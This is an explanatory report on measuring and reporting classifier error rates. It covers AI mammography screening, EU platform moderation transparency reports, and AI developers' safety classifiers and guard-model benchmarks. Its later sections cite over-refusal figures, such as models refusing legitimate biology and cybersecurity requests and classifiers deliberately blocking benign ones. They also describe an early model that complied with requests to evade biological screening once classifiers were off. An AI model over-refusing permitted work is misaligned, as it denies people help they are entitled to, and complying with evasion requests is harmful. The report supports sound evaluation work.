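
The two rows on children come from *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the counts from other figures where a paper did not report them. The last row comes from *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, which included only studies that had tested their program on outside data. Those studies may be more careful than average.

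The number of usable studies also overstates how completely the original papers reported their results, because reviewers calculate some of the missing figures themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Overnight Pulse Oximetry* pooled all 25 of its studies, but only 13 had printed the confusion matrix. The reviewers calculated the other 12 matrices from sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients with the disease.

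These studies don't show whether STARD-AI has helped, because most were published before it. But diagnostic studies in general report only about half of the items on an earlier checklist, STARD 2015, and that share has not clearly risen over time.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of good reporting and of how long it can take. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two breast cancer screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. In both groups, the radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further examination, and a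 pathologist's report on tissue samples established whether she had cancer.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the first results for all the women in the trial. The table converts the trial's counts to rates per 1,000 women screened.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 |
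| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 30.5% | 25.5% |

The procedure with AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, and needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Reports have to give the detection and recall rates together because a programme can find more cancers by recalling more women. In Germany, KVSH's *PRAIM Studie* gives a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, close to the Swedish figure, but a recall rate of 37.4 per 1,000, so only about 18% of the German recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

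Hernström and colleagues calculate the false positive rate by dividing false alarms by all women screened, including those with cancer, whereas the FPR as defined here divides by only the women without cancer. For the standard group, they divide 765 false alarms by 52,872 women to get 1.45%. Dividing by the women without cancer would raise the rate only to 1.46%, because so few women had cancer. On a test set in which half the cases were harmful, dividing by all cases would halve the FPR.

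These rates also describe radiologists working with the AI, not the AI alone. The AI gave 3,800 mammograms a score of 10. Recalling every woman with that score would have caused at least 3,380 false alarms, more than four times the 772 that occurred. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the highest risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 in that group. A platform where moderators check every flag before acting on it also has two sets of rates, one for the classifier alone and one for the classifier and moderators together.

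### Cancers that surface between screens

The 2025 results did not include sensitivity. Doctors had examined the women they recalled, but they could not reasonably take tissue samples from the other 50,000 or so in each group to look for the few missed cancers. This is another case of partial verification, which screening programmes deal with by waiting, because a missed cancer often causes symptoms before the next screen. Cancer registries record these diagnoses, which are called interval cancers.

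Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. They had to allow two years for cancers to surface, and the plan added six months for the registry to record them. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. These numbers complete the confusion matrix if none of the interval cancers occurred in women who had been recalled and then cleared.

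| Group | True label | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | Cancer | 338 | 82 | 420 |
| With AI | No cancer | 772 | 51,851 | 52,623 |
| Standard | Cancer | 262 | 93 | 355 |
| Standard | No cancer | 765 | 51,752 | 52,517 |

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (95% interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Accuracy was 98.4% in both groups, so reporting it alone would not have shown the difference in sensitivity. Classifying every woman as healthy would have given a higher accuracy, about 99%.

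The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with AI. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had planned to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so, since the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the result does not establish a decrease, although ecancer presents it as a 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but the reduction in interval cancers was not.

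### What follow-up can miss

Random assignment should have given the trial's two groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 and the standard group 355. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards.

The most likely explanation is that many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. When the standard procedure missed such a cancer, nobody diagnosed it during the follow-up, so the woman counted as a true negative. The standard group's sensitivity of 73.8% is therefore probably too high. If cancer had been as common in that group as in the AI group, there would have been about 419 cases, and finding 262 of them would be a sensitivity of 63%. The AI group's sensitivity is probably too high for the same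 reason, by an unknown amount.

Detecting more cancers does not establish that finding them early helps patients. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that detections of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This suggests that the AI was not mainly finding harmless growths, although some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble.

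Sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that period. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. Both figures are much lower than the Swedish ones, partly because they describe a single reader and partly because longer follow-up finds more cancers that count as misses.

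Leaving out interval cancers makes a screening test look much better. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newest version of an AI system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. If the two types occurred in the same proportions as in MASAI's standard group, the figure for all cancers would be about 81%. The older version had given its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers, so the update improved results only for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

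### What carries over to safety classifiers

The Norwegian result suggests that a classifier tested on messages that an earlier filter or a moderator caught may do much worse on the kinds that got through. Evaluators should therefore also test it on harmful messages from other sources, such as user complaints or random samples of messages the filter let through, and report the TPR for each source separately.

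Random assignment also lets an operator compare two classifiers' TPRs without anyone reading the messages that passed. Suppose the operator sends 100,000 randomly chosen messages to the old classifier and another 100,000 to a new one, and reviewers check every flag. If they confirm 600 harmful messages from the first set and 750 from the second, the new classifier's TPR is about 25% higher in relative terms, because both sets should contain about the same number of harmful messages. The comparison does not give the TPRs themselves, which could be 60% and 75% or 6% and 7.5%. In MASAI, this method would have given a 29% advantage for the AI procedure a year before the interval cancers were published, but the sensitivities published later differ by only 9% in relative terms, probably because of the slow-growing cancers.

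Waiting for missed cases to surface works less well outside medicine. A missed tumour keeps growing, and a national health system is likely to record it eventually, but a message that helped someone commit fraud may never be traced back to the filter that passed it. Operators therefore have to look for misses by sampling passed messages, which takes days instead of years.

People change their messages to get past a filter, so a TPR measured on last year's attacks may be out of date. Tumours don't change in response to screening software, but medical rates can drift for other reasons. When researchers in the British study ran Google's system at 12 sites, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold. An operator facing deliberate evasion has more reason than a hospital to repeat the measurement regularly.

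The true labels are usually more reliable in medicine as well. A pathologist examines tissue rather than the mammogram, whereas a moderator judges the same message that the classifier saw. But some medical reference standards are weak too. Hansun, Argha and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Based Methods for Tuberculosis Detection*, found that 103 of 152 studies used human readers as a reference standard, 43 used bacteriological tests and 24 reported no reference standard (some studies used more than one). The AI programs' average specificity was 93.7% in the studies with human readers and 86.6% in those with bacteriological tests. The studies differ in other ways, but we would expect this difference if the programs make some of the same mistakes as the readers.

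*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, notes that STARD-AI and similar guidelines require authors to describe their reference standard but not to show that it is independent of the test. The review cites a label that caught only 27% of true cases when checked against tissue samples. A program that reproduced that label exactly would get a perfect score against it but miss almost three quarters of true cases.

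## How online platforms report automated moderation

Online platforms usually rely on their own moderators, not independent experts, to decide whether a post removed by a classifier broke the rules. For years, each company also chose which error rates to publish, if any. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires some of these figures. Under Article 15(1)(e), a platform's transparency report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of its automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language.

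### Three rates without formulas

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the template for these reports. Very large platforms first had to use it for reports covering the second half of 2025, which were due in February 2026. They must enter accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1, with separate rows for each classifier. They also give separate figures for content they moderated on their own initiative and content that others reported to them.

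The regulation does not define accuracy, precision or recall. Under its instructions, platforms report all three "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this means that recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision, because removed posts include no true or false negatives. In the running example, a platform that removed the 258 flagged messages would report 23% for both accuracy and precision, and 100% for recall. To find the true recall of 60%, it would also have to sample the messages it did not remove.

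The false positive rate has no separate cell. It is listed, with the true negative rate and the false negative rate, as an example of what a platform may discuss in a free-text field. The platform must also use that field to explain how it calculated its indicators, so readers have to look there for the denominators.

### Working back to the confusion matrix

If a platform calculates all three rates from the same cases, a reader can recover the proportions of the confusion matrix. For each true positive there are 1/precision − 1 false positives and 1/recall − 1 false negatives, and all the errors together make up 1 − accuracy of the cases. Therefore

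true positives as a share of all cases = (1 − accuracy) / (1/precision + 1/recall − 2).

Dividing the share of cases that are true positives by recall gives the prevalence, the share of cases that break the rules. In the running example, the formula correctly gives 0.6% true positives and a prevalence of 1%.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the files that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The figures for these platforms come from their paper, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to these figures.

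| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
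| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's automated systems missed 48% of violating content, but their accuracy rounds to 100% because violating content was rare among the cases counted. YouTube's accuracy on user content is almost the same as it would be if it removed nothing. Its recall of 15 in every 10,000 violating items seems too low to describe what its automated systems detect. YouTube may have counted only items removed without human involvement and divided them by all violating items. Its figures are also approximate because it filed ranges instead of single values.

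At Pinterest and X, about three quarters of the cases would have to be violations, which can't be true of ordinary posts. These platforms may have tested their systems on content that a user had reported or a classifier had already flagged. If so, the tests leave out violations that no user reported and no classifier flagged, so the recall is too high. Their precision isn't comparable with Facebook's, because precision depends on the share of cases that are violations.

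Snapchat's reported precision of 94%, recall of 95% and accuracy of 84% are inconsistent. That precision and recall imply about 6.4 false positives and 5.3 false negatives for every 100 true positives, so accuracy would be at least 100/111.7, or about 90%, and higher with any true negatives. Rounding can't explain the gap. Averaging over countries can't either, if Snap weighted the countries the same way for all three rates, because the average accuracy would still be at least about 88%. Either the rates describe different sets of cases or at least one of them is wrong.

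### What TikTok's recall measures

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. According to TikTok's report, quoted by Social Media Today (2026), automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The file that Trujillo and colleagues analysed lists the same two numbers as recall and precision.

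The 97.6% figure is a share of automated decisions, so it measures precision. If it applies to the roughly 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million of those removals were mistakes.

The 93.8% seems to be the automated share of TikTok's enforcement. Violating videos that neither the software nor a moderator detected are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the classifier in the running example removes its 60 harmful messages and moderators remove 4 of the other 40. The automated share is 60/64, or 94%, but the classifier's TPR is 60%, and 36 harmful messages remain online.

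TikTok's accuracy figure supports this interpretation. If a platform counts only content that it removed or should have removed, with no true negatives, a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8% give an accuracy of 91.7%. TikTok reported 91.8%, and rounding could explain the difference.

In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) treated the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If the 97.6% figure is still based on appeals, every removal that nobody contested counts as correct, and the true precision is probably lower.

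### Removal counts and appeals

Platforms have long published how much they remove, but these counts are hard to interpret. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, a quarter of the figure for the second half. However, the second-half total was the first in TikTok's DSA reports to include comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated. Even if the counting method stays the same, a rise in removals could mean more violations, better detection or more mistakes.

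Appeals seem to offer a way to separate these explanations. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy tries this with Meta's rules on adult nudity and sexual activity. In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions under these rules roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that Meta wrongly removed at least some more content.

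This is a reasonable conclusion about the number of mistakes, but it does not show that precision fell. If Meta had taken twice as many actions at the same precision, it would have made twice as many mistakes. Successful appeals per action rose only slightly, if at all, while the reversal rate (successful appeals divided by all appeals) more than doubled. Anyone who mistook the reversal rate for an error rate would have concluded that Meta's decisions were wrong more than twice as often as before.

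A reversal rate depends on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes the 258 flagged messages in the running example, 198 of them wrongly. Twenty of the wrongly affected users appeal, and all of them win. If five of the 60 users who broke the rules also appeal and lose, the reversal rate is 20/25, or 80%. If all 60 appeal and lose, it is 20/80, or 25%. Precision is 23% in both cases. Dividing the reversals by all removals gives 20/258, or 8%, far below the 77% of removals that were wrong.

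Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 471,892 appeals against account locks worldwide in the second half of 2025. Snap reinstated 31,951 accounts, or 6.8%. The reinstatement rate was 23% for spam, 16% for weapons and 2.6% for sexual content. Snap may make more mistakes about spam, or users locked out for different reasons may differ in how readily they appeal.

In the same report, the column heading "% of the Total Reports Enforced by Snap" is easy to misread. The entry for sexual content, 61.8%, is the share of all report-based enforcement actions that concerned sexual content. Snap took 4.2 million enforcement actions in response to 8.2 million reports of sexual content, which is 51%.

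The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. The eight platforms in the study by Trujillo and colleagues logged 630 million decisions in six months, so reversals are a small share of the total, but this doesn't show that the other decisions were right.

### Prevalence among views

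Reviewers can also label a sample of what people see to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. Meta calls the result prevalence, and Snap and YouTube call it the violative view rate. Snap reports about 0.01%, or one violating view in 10,000. The European Commission's template also requires such a measure, again in a free-text field.

Counting views instead of posts gives more weight to a harmful post that a million people see than to one that nobody sees. View counts are therefore a good measure of what users are exposed to, but they do not measure how much the classifier misses. Suppose the platform in the running example removes all flagged messages before anyone sees them, and every other message gets one view. Then 40 of 9,742 views, or 0.4%, are of harmful messages. A platform with no classifier would have the same prevalence if its users had posted only those 9,742 messages.

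Prevalence can also change when users' behaviour does not. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in the violative view rate in 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

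On Facebook, prevalence in the same category fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the fall to large language models used in enforcement. But Meta had announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the new method. If the models used for enforcement and those used for measurement miss the same violations, those violations will not appear in the prevalence figure.

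### The case for precision and recall

Davy argues that platforms should publish precision and recall directly. Counts of removals and appeals describe what a system did, but only people can judge whether it was right. A platform can sample from everything its users post, whereas criminologists have to estimate unreported crime from surveys. Companies already calculate such measures for their own decisions. The two rates also correspond to rights that the DSA protects, since recall reflects how well users are protected from harmful content and precision reflects how far the platform restricts legitimate speech.

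According to Davy, the DSA requires mostly counts because its drafters started from what companies already published. A questionnaire in the 2020 consultation asked companies which figures their voluntary reports contained, and its list of figures closely resembles the one in the law. Davy calls the accuracy indicators published so far under Article 15(1)(e) essentially meaningless. The Snapchat and YouTube figures above support this view, but Facebook's recall of 52% is informative, and a company would probably not choose to advertise it.

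In 2019, a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook made a similar request, recommending that the company publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. They also wanted it to publish reversal rates, but not as the only measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although, as Davy points out, it already used them internally. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, found that Snap and YouTube can also evaluate their safety measures internally but publish little evidence that those measures work.

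Meta has since started to publish one of the two rates, precision. *Precision* (2025) defines it as the share of content Meta acted on that violated its rules, estimated from samples. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%. Davy's complaint that Meta publishes no precision figures is therefore out of date. The worldwide figures include decisions by human reviewers, so they do not conflict with the 96% that Facebook reported for automated removals in the EU.

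Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted, and roughly a tenth of those removals were wrong. Meta also reports the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content, which is a much larger denominator. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period.

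Ambiguous cases are a weak reason to withhold precision. Suppose reviewers check the 258 flagged messages and agree that 50 are harmful and 188 are harmless, but can't agree on the other 20. Precision is then between 19% (50/258) and 27% (70/258), so most flags are wrong either way. Meta also publishes prevalence, which requires reviewers to make the same judgements.

Facebook's reply is more convincing for recall, because even a small share of the passed messages is large compared with the number of harmful ones. If reviewers disagreed about 1% of the 9,742 passed messages, there would be about 97 disputed messages in addition to the 40 clear misses. The TPR would be 60% if none of the disputed messages were harmful and 30% if all of them were. This seems to be a practical problem, since changes in reviewers' training and workflow raised Instagram's measured prevalence of nudity by about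 half. A platform could still publish both ends of the range and the number of disputed cases. Facebook and Instagram now report recall in the EU, so doing so is evidently feasible.

### Checking the reports against the database

Platforms also have to log each moderation decision, with reasons, in the European Commission's Transparency Database. The Commission expects the new template to make it easier to check the reports against this database (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo and colleagues compared the two and found large gaps. The table shows, in millions, the actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

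| Platform | In the report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 | 183.9 |
| TikTok | 258.7 | 169.2 |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 | 0.17 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.69 |
| X | 20.9 | none |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 | 0.15 |

The two sources also disagree about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. This affects the accuracy figures because they are supposed to cover automatically removed content, and the platforms do not apply that term consistently.

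Few platforms gave the breakdown by language that the law requires. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Pinterest gave no breakdown, and the study gives conflicting accounts of LinkedIn. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country. Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content. A national average can hide poor results in a language that few people in the country speak.

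Published figures can also change. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) records that the company released its EU data on 27 February 2026 and replaced it with a second version on 1 April. According to Snap's *Transparency Hub*, the company also changed several of its calculation and classification methods to fit the template, so comparisons with its earlier reports are unreliable.

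Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, proposed this kind of cross-check before the template took effect. They point out that platforms supply both sources, so agreement between the sources shows only that a platform reports consistently. They also propose that regulators or approved researchers use Article 40 of the DSA to compare the database with the platform's own records of moderated content, which could reveal unreported or misdescribed decisions. Estimating recall would also require a random sample of the content the platform left online.

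## How AI developers and benchmarks report safety classifiers

Guard models have no common standard of evaluation, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Developers, outside researchers and leaderboards therefore each choose which error rates to publish and which cases to test, whereas very large platforms in the EU must all fill in the same template.

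### OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input and classify a text by whether it breaks that policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) has ten tables of results for them, but only two report their performance as classifiers.

OpenAI reports "multi-policy accuracy" for its gpt-oss-safeguard models. It gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. These figures are low partly because the test is strict. A model with an independent 93% chance of judging each of ten policies correctly would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies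 came with each text or how many texts broke none of them, so readers can't calculate the score for always answering "no violation".

The second table gives F1 on two public datasets. The smaller model scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.9% on ToxicChat. If 7.1% of the ToxicChat prompts were toxic, as in the full dataset, an F1 of 79.9% could come from a model that misses a third of toxic prompts and flags no harmless ones, or from one that catches every toxic prompt and flags 3.8% of harmless ones. OpenAI gives no TPR, FPR or label counts for either dataset, and doesn't say which of the models' three levels of reasoning effort it used.

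The other eight tables report how the models perform as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. Their figures are easy to mistake for classification results. For example, the smaller model's score of 0.585 for non-violent illicit requests is the share of its own replies to such requests that were not unsafe, rather than the share of the requests that it recognised.

### Refusals, classifier verdicts and grades

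AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model that describes the model and its safety tests. Many of these tests measure the model's own replies, and a separate program, the grader, often decides whether a reply counts as safe. A classifier that screens the conversation is a third program. Readers need to know whether a percentage describes the model, the grader or the classifier.

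OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions stayed within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI measured this rate without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. The rate is not a classifier's TPR. It also differs from a refusal rate, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it.

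A good classifier can hide a model's failure to refuse if testing covers only the complete product. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers asked for help with evading biological screening. Every version with the full safeguards refused. But an early version rarely refused with the classifiers switched off, unlike previous models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test even with the classifiers off.

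A harmful request succeeds only if the model complies and the classifier misses it. Suppose the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 20%. If the two failures are independent, 2% of harmful requests succeed, but if the classifier misses every request that the model complies with, 10% succeed. A harmless request is stopped if either the model refuses it or the classifier blocks it. If the model refuses 3% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 2%, together they stop between 3% and 5%, depending on how many requests both stop. The separate rates don't determine the combined rates, so a developer also has to test the model and classifier together.

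Graders also make errors. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI says it manually checked the failures on a self-harm test with images and found that the grader had wrongly marked replies as unsafe.

### Separate sets of harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results by true label, giving the share of harmful requests that received a harmless reply and, separately, the share of benign requests that the model refused. Each rate is calculated from requests with only one true label, so the harmful and benign sets can differ in size and come from different sources. If a developer tests a classifier this way, the harmful set gives its TPR and the benign set gives its FPR.

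Readers need the refusal rates on both harmful and legitimate requests to distinguish a better model from a more cautious one. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Results on the malicious requests alone would have shown only an improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of request compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, which extra caution alone could not explain.

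Scores close to 100% are easier to compare as error rates. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model replied harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not reply harmlessly to about 2.2% of these requests, nearly three times the rate of about 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

The two rates can be paired only if they describe the same version of a system with the same safeguards and settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model with different safeguards. Fable's are stricter for biology and cybersecurity. For version 5.1, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, but its comments on false positives concern Fable's classifiers, so combining the two would not accurately describe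 either product.

Anthropic also defines false positives differently from this report, counting only uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". It set a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so the model's classifiers block some benign requests on purpose. Those requests are false positives if the true label is "harmless", but may not be under Anthropic's definition.

A model's settings can vary between users too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high-risk. A refusal rate measured with the strict setting shouldn't be paired with an over-refusal rate measured with the normal one, just as a classifier's TPR and FPR shouldn't come from different thresholds.

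Even a properly matched pair can mislead if the harmless requests are too easy. They need to be on the same topics as the harmful ones, or a model that refuses every question about biology could get a perfect score on both sets.

Difficult harmful requests cause the opposite problem. OpenAI built its main test set around cases that its existing models did not handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate a new model's lead over those existing models.

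### Flag rates in live use

When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no such fallback. This is a flag rate over all traffic, not an FPR, though if harmful sessions are rare, it implies that at most about 5% of harmless sessions trigger a fallback. It gives no information about the TPR, since a classifier that never flagged anything would leave 100% of sessions without a fallback.

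The flag rate also depends on what people ask, so the average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often a biologist's questions will be flagged. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

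*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. An 85% cut could take the block rate from 4% to 0.6%, or from 1% to 0.15%. To judge the change, a reader would also need to know whether the classifiers now catch fewer harmful requests.

### A benchmark that ranks by recall

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models on 79,331 items. They combined four datasets and kept only material relevant to eight types of harm, such as violence and threats. Of the items kept, 43,393 are unsafe and 35,938 are safe. All the safe items come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts.

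The ranking uses recall (TPR) because Harsh and colleagues consider missed harm a greater risk than false alarms. Their tables do not list FPRs, but a reader can work them out from recall and precision. Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 83.97% of the unsafe items, or 36,437. Its precision of 68.79% means it flagged about 52,970 items, so it wrongly flagged about 16,530 safe items, or 46% of all the safe items.

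| Model | Rank by recall | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Rank by TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1 | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.38 | 7 |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 2 | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.46 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 5 | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.44 | 2 |
| PoliteGuard (110M) | 9 | 58.7% | 53.7% | 0.05 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 11 | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.34 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 13 | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.18 | 12 |

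A rule that labels every item "unsafe" would come first in the recall ranking. PoliteGuard, which was built to detect impoliteness, performs close to chance but ranks above ShieldGemma, which is much better at distinguishing safe items from unsafe ones.

Qwen3Guard ranks first because Harsh and colleagues counted its third verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted that verdict as safe, Qwen3Guard's TPR would have been 46.8% and its FPR about 6.9%, and it would have ranked tenth. They argue that catching 37 percentage points more harmful content outweighs the extra false alarms. But only about 53% of the items that Qwen3Guard called controversial were unsafe, slightly less than the 55% in the whole test set, so flagging the same number of items at random would have caught about as much harmful content.

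The paper also includes confusion matrices, but they contradict its tables for every model except Qwen3Guard. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the false positive rate is 21% according to the matrix and 7% according to the tables. The published accuracy and AUC are consistent with 7%, so the matrices are probably wrong.

The FPRs are not forecasts for ordinary traffic, because most of the safe items were borderline. An item from RealToxicityPrompts counts as unsafe if Perspective API gave it a toxicity score above 0.5, and 79% of the safe items scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Qwen3Guard flagged about 52% of these borderline items and 25% of the safe items with lower scores. The labels may also be unreliable, because each score averages the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation, while the guard models judged only prompts.

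For some types of harm, the benchmark has no suitable harmless cases. Several models caught more than 95% of the violent items, but many of those items come from datasets that supplied only unsafe ones. These results therefore don't measure how often the same models would flag a harmless question about violence.

The TPR of 24.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard here is also far below what OpenAI's own result implies. OpenAI reported an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat, which requires a TPR of at least about 66%. The two tests used different content, labels and written policies, and the model's verdicts depend on the policy it is given.

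### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag*, Hu's July 2026 benchmark, uses about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets. Roughly half the items are harmful. It reports the FPR and miss rate for each model on each dataset, and Hu also released every verdict, so anyone can rebuild the confusion matrices. The table shows averages over the seven datasets for four of the general-purpose models.

| Model | Accuracy | FPR | Miss rate | TPR − FPR |
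|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.65 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.08 |

The first two models have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Hu summarises this "error direction" as FPR minus miss rate, which is positive for models that flag too much. The score doesn't measure how well a model discriminates, since a perfect classifier and a coin flip both get 0.

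On the Ethics dataset, which describes moral and immoral actions, Llama-3.1-8B flagged every item. Part of the cause was the prompt, in which the answer "A" flagged an item and "B" passed it. When Hu swapped the two letters, the model's FPR on Ethics fell from 100% to 42%, and its miss rate rose from 0% to 17%. Reports on general-purpose models should therefore include the exact prompt, just as reports on classifiers that output scores should include the threshold.

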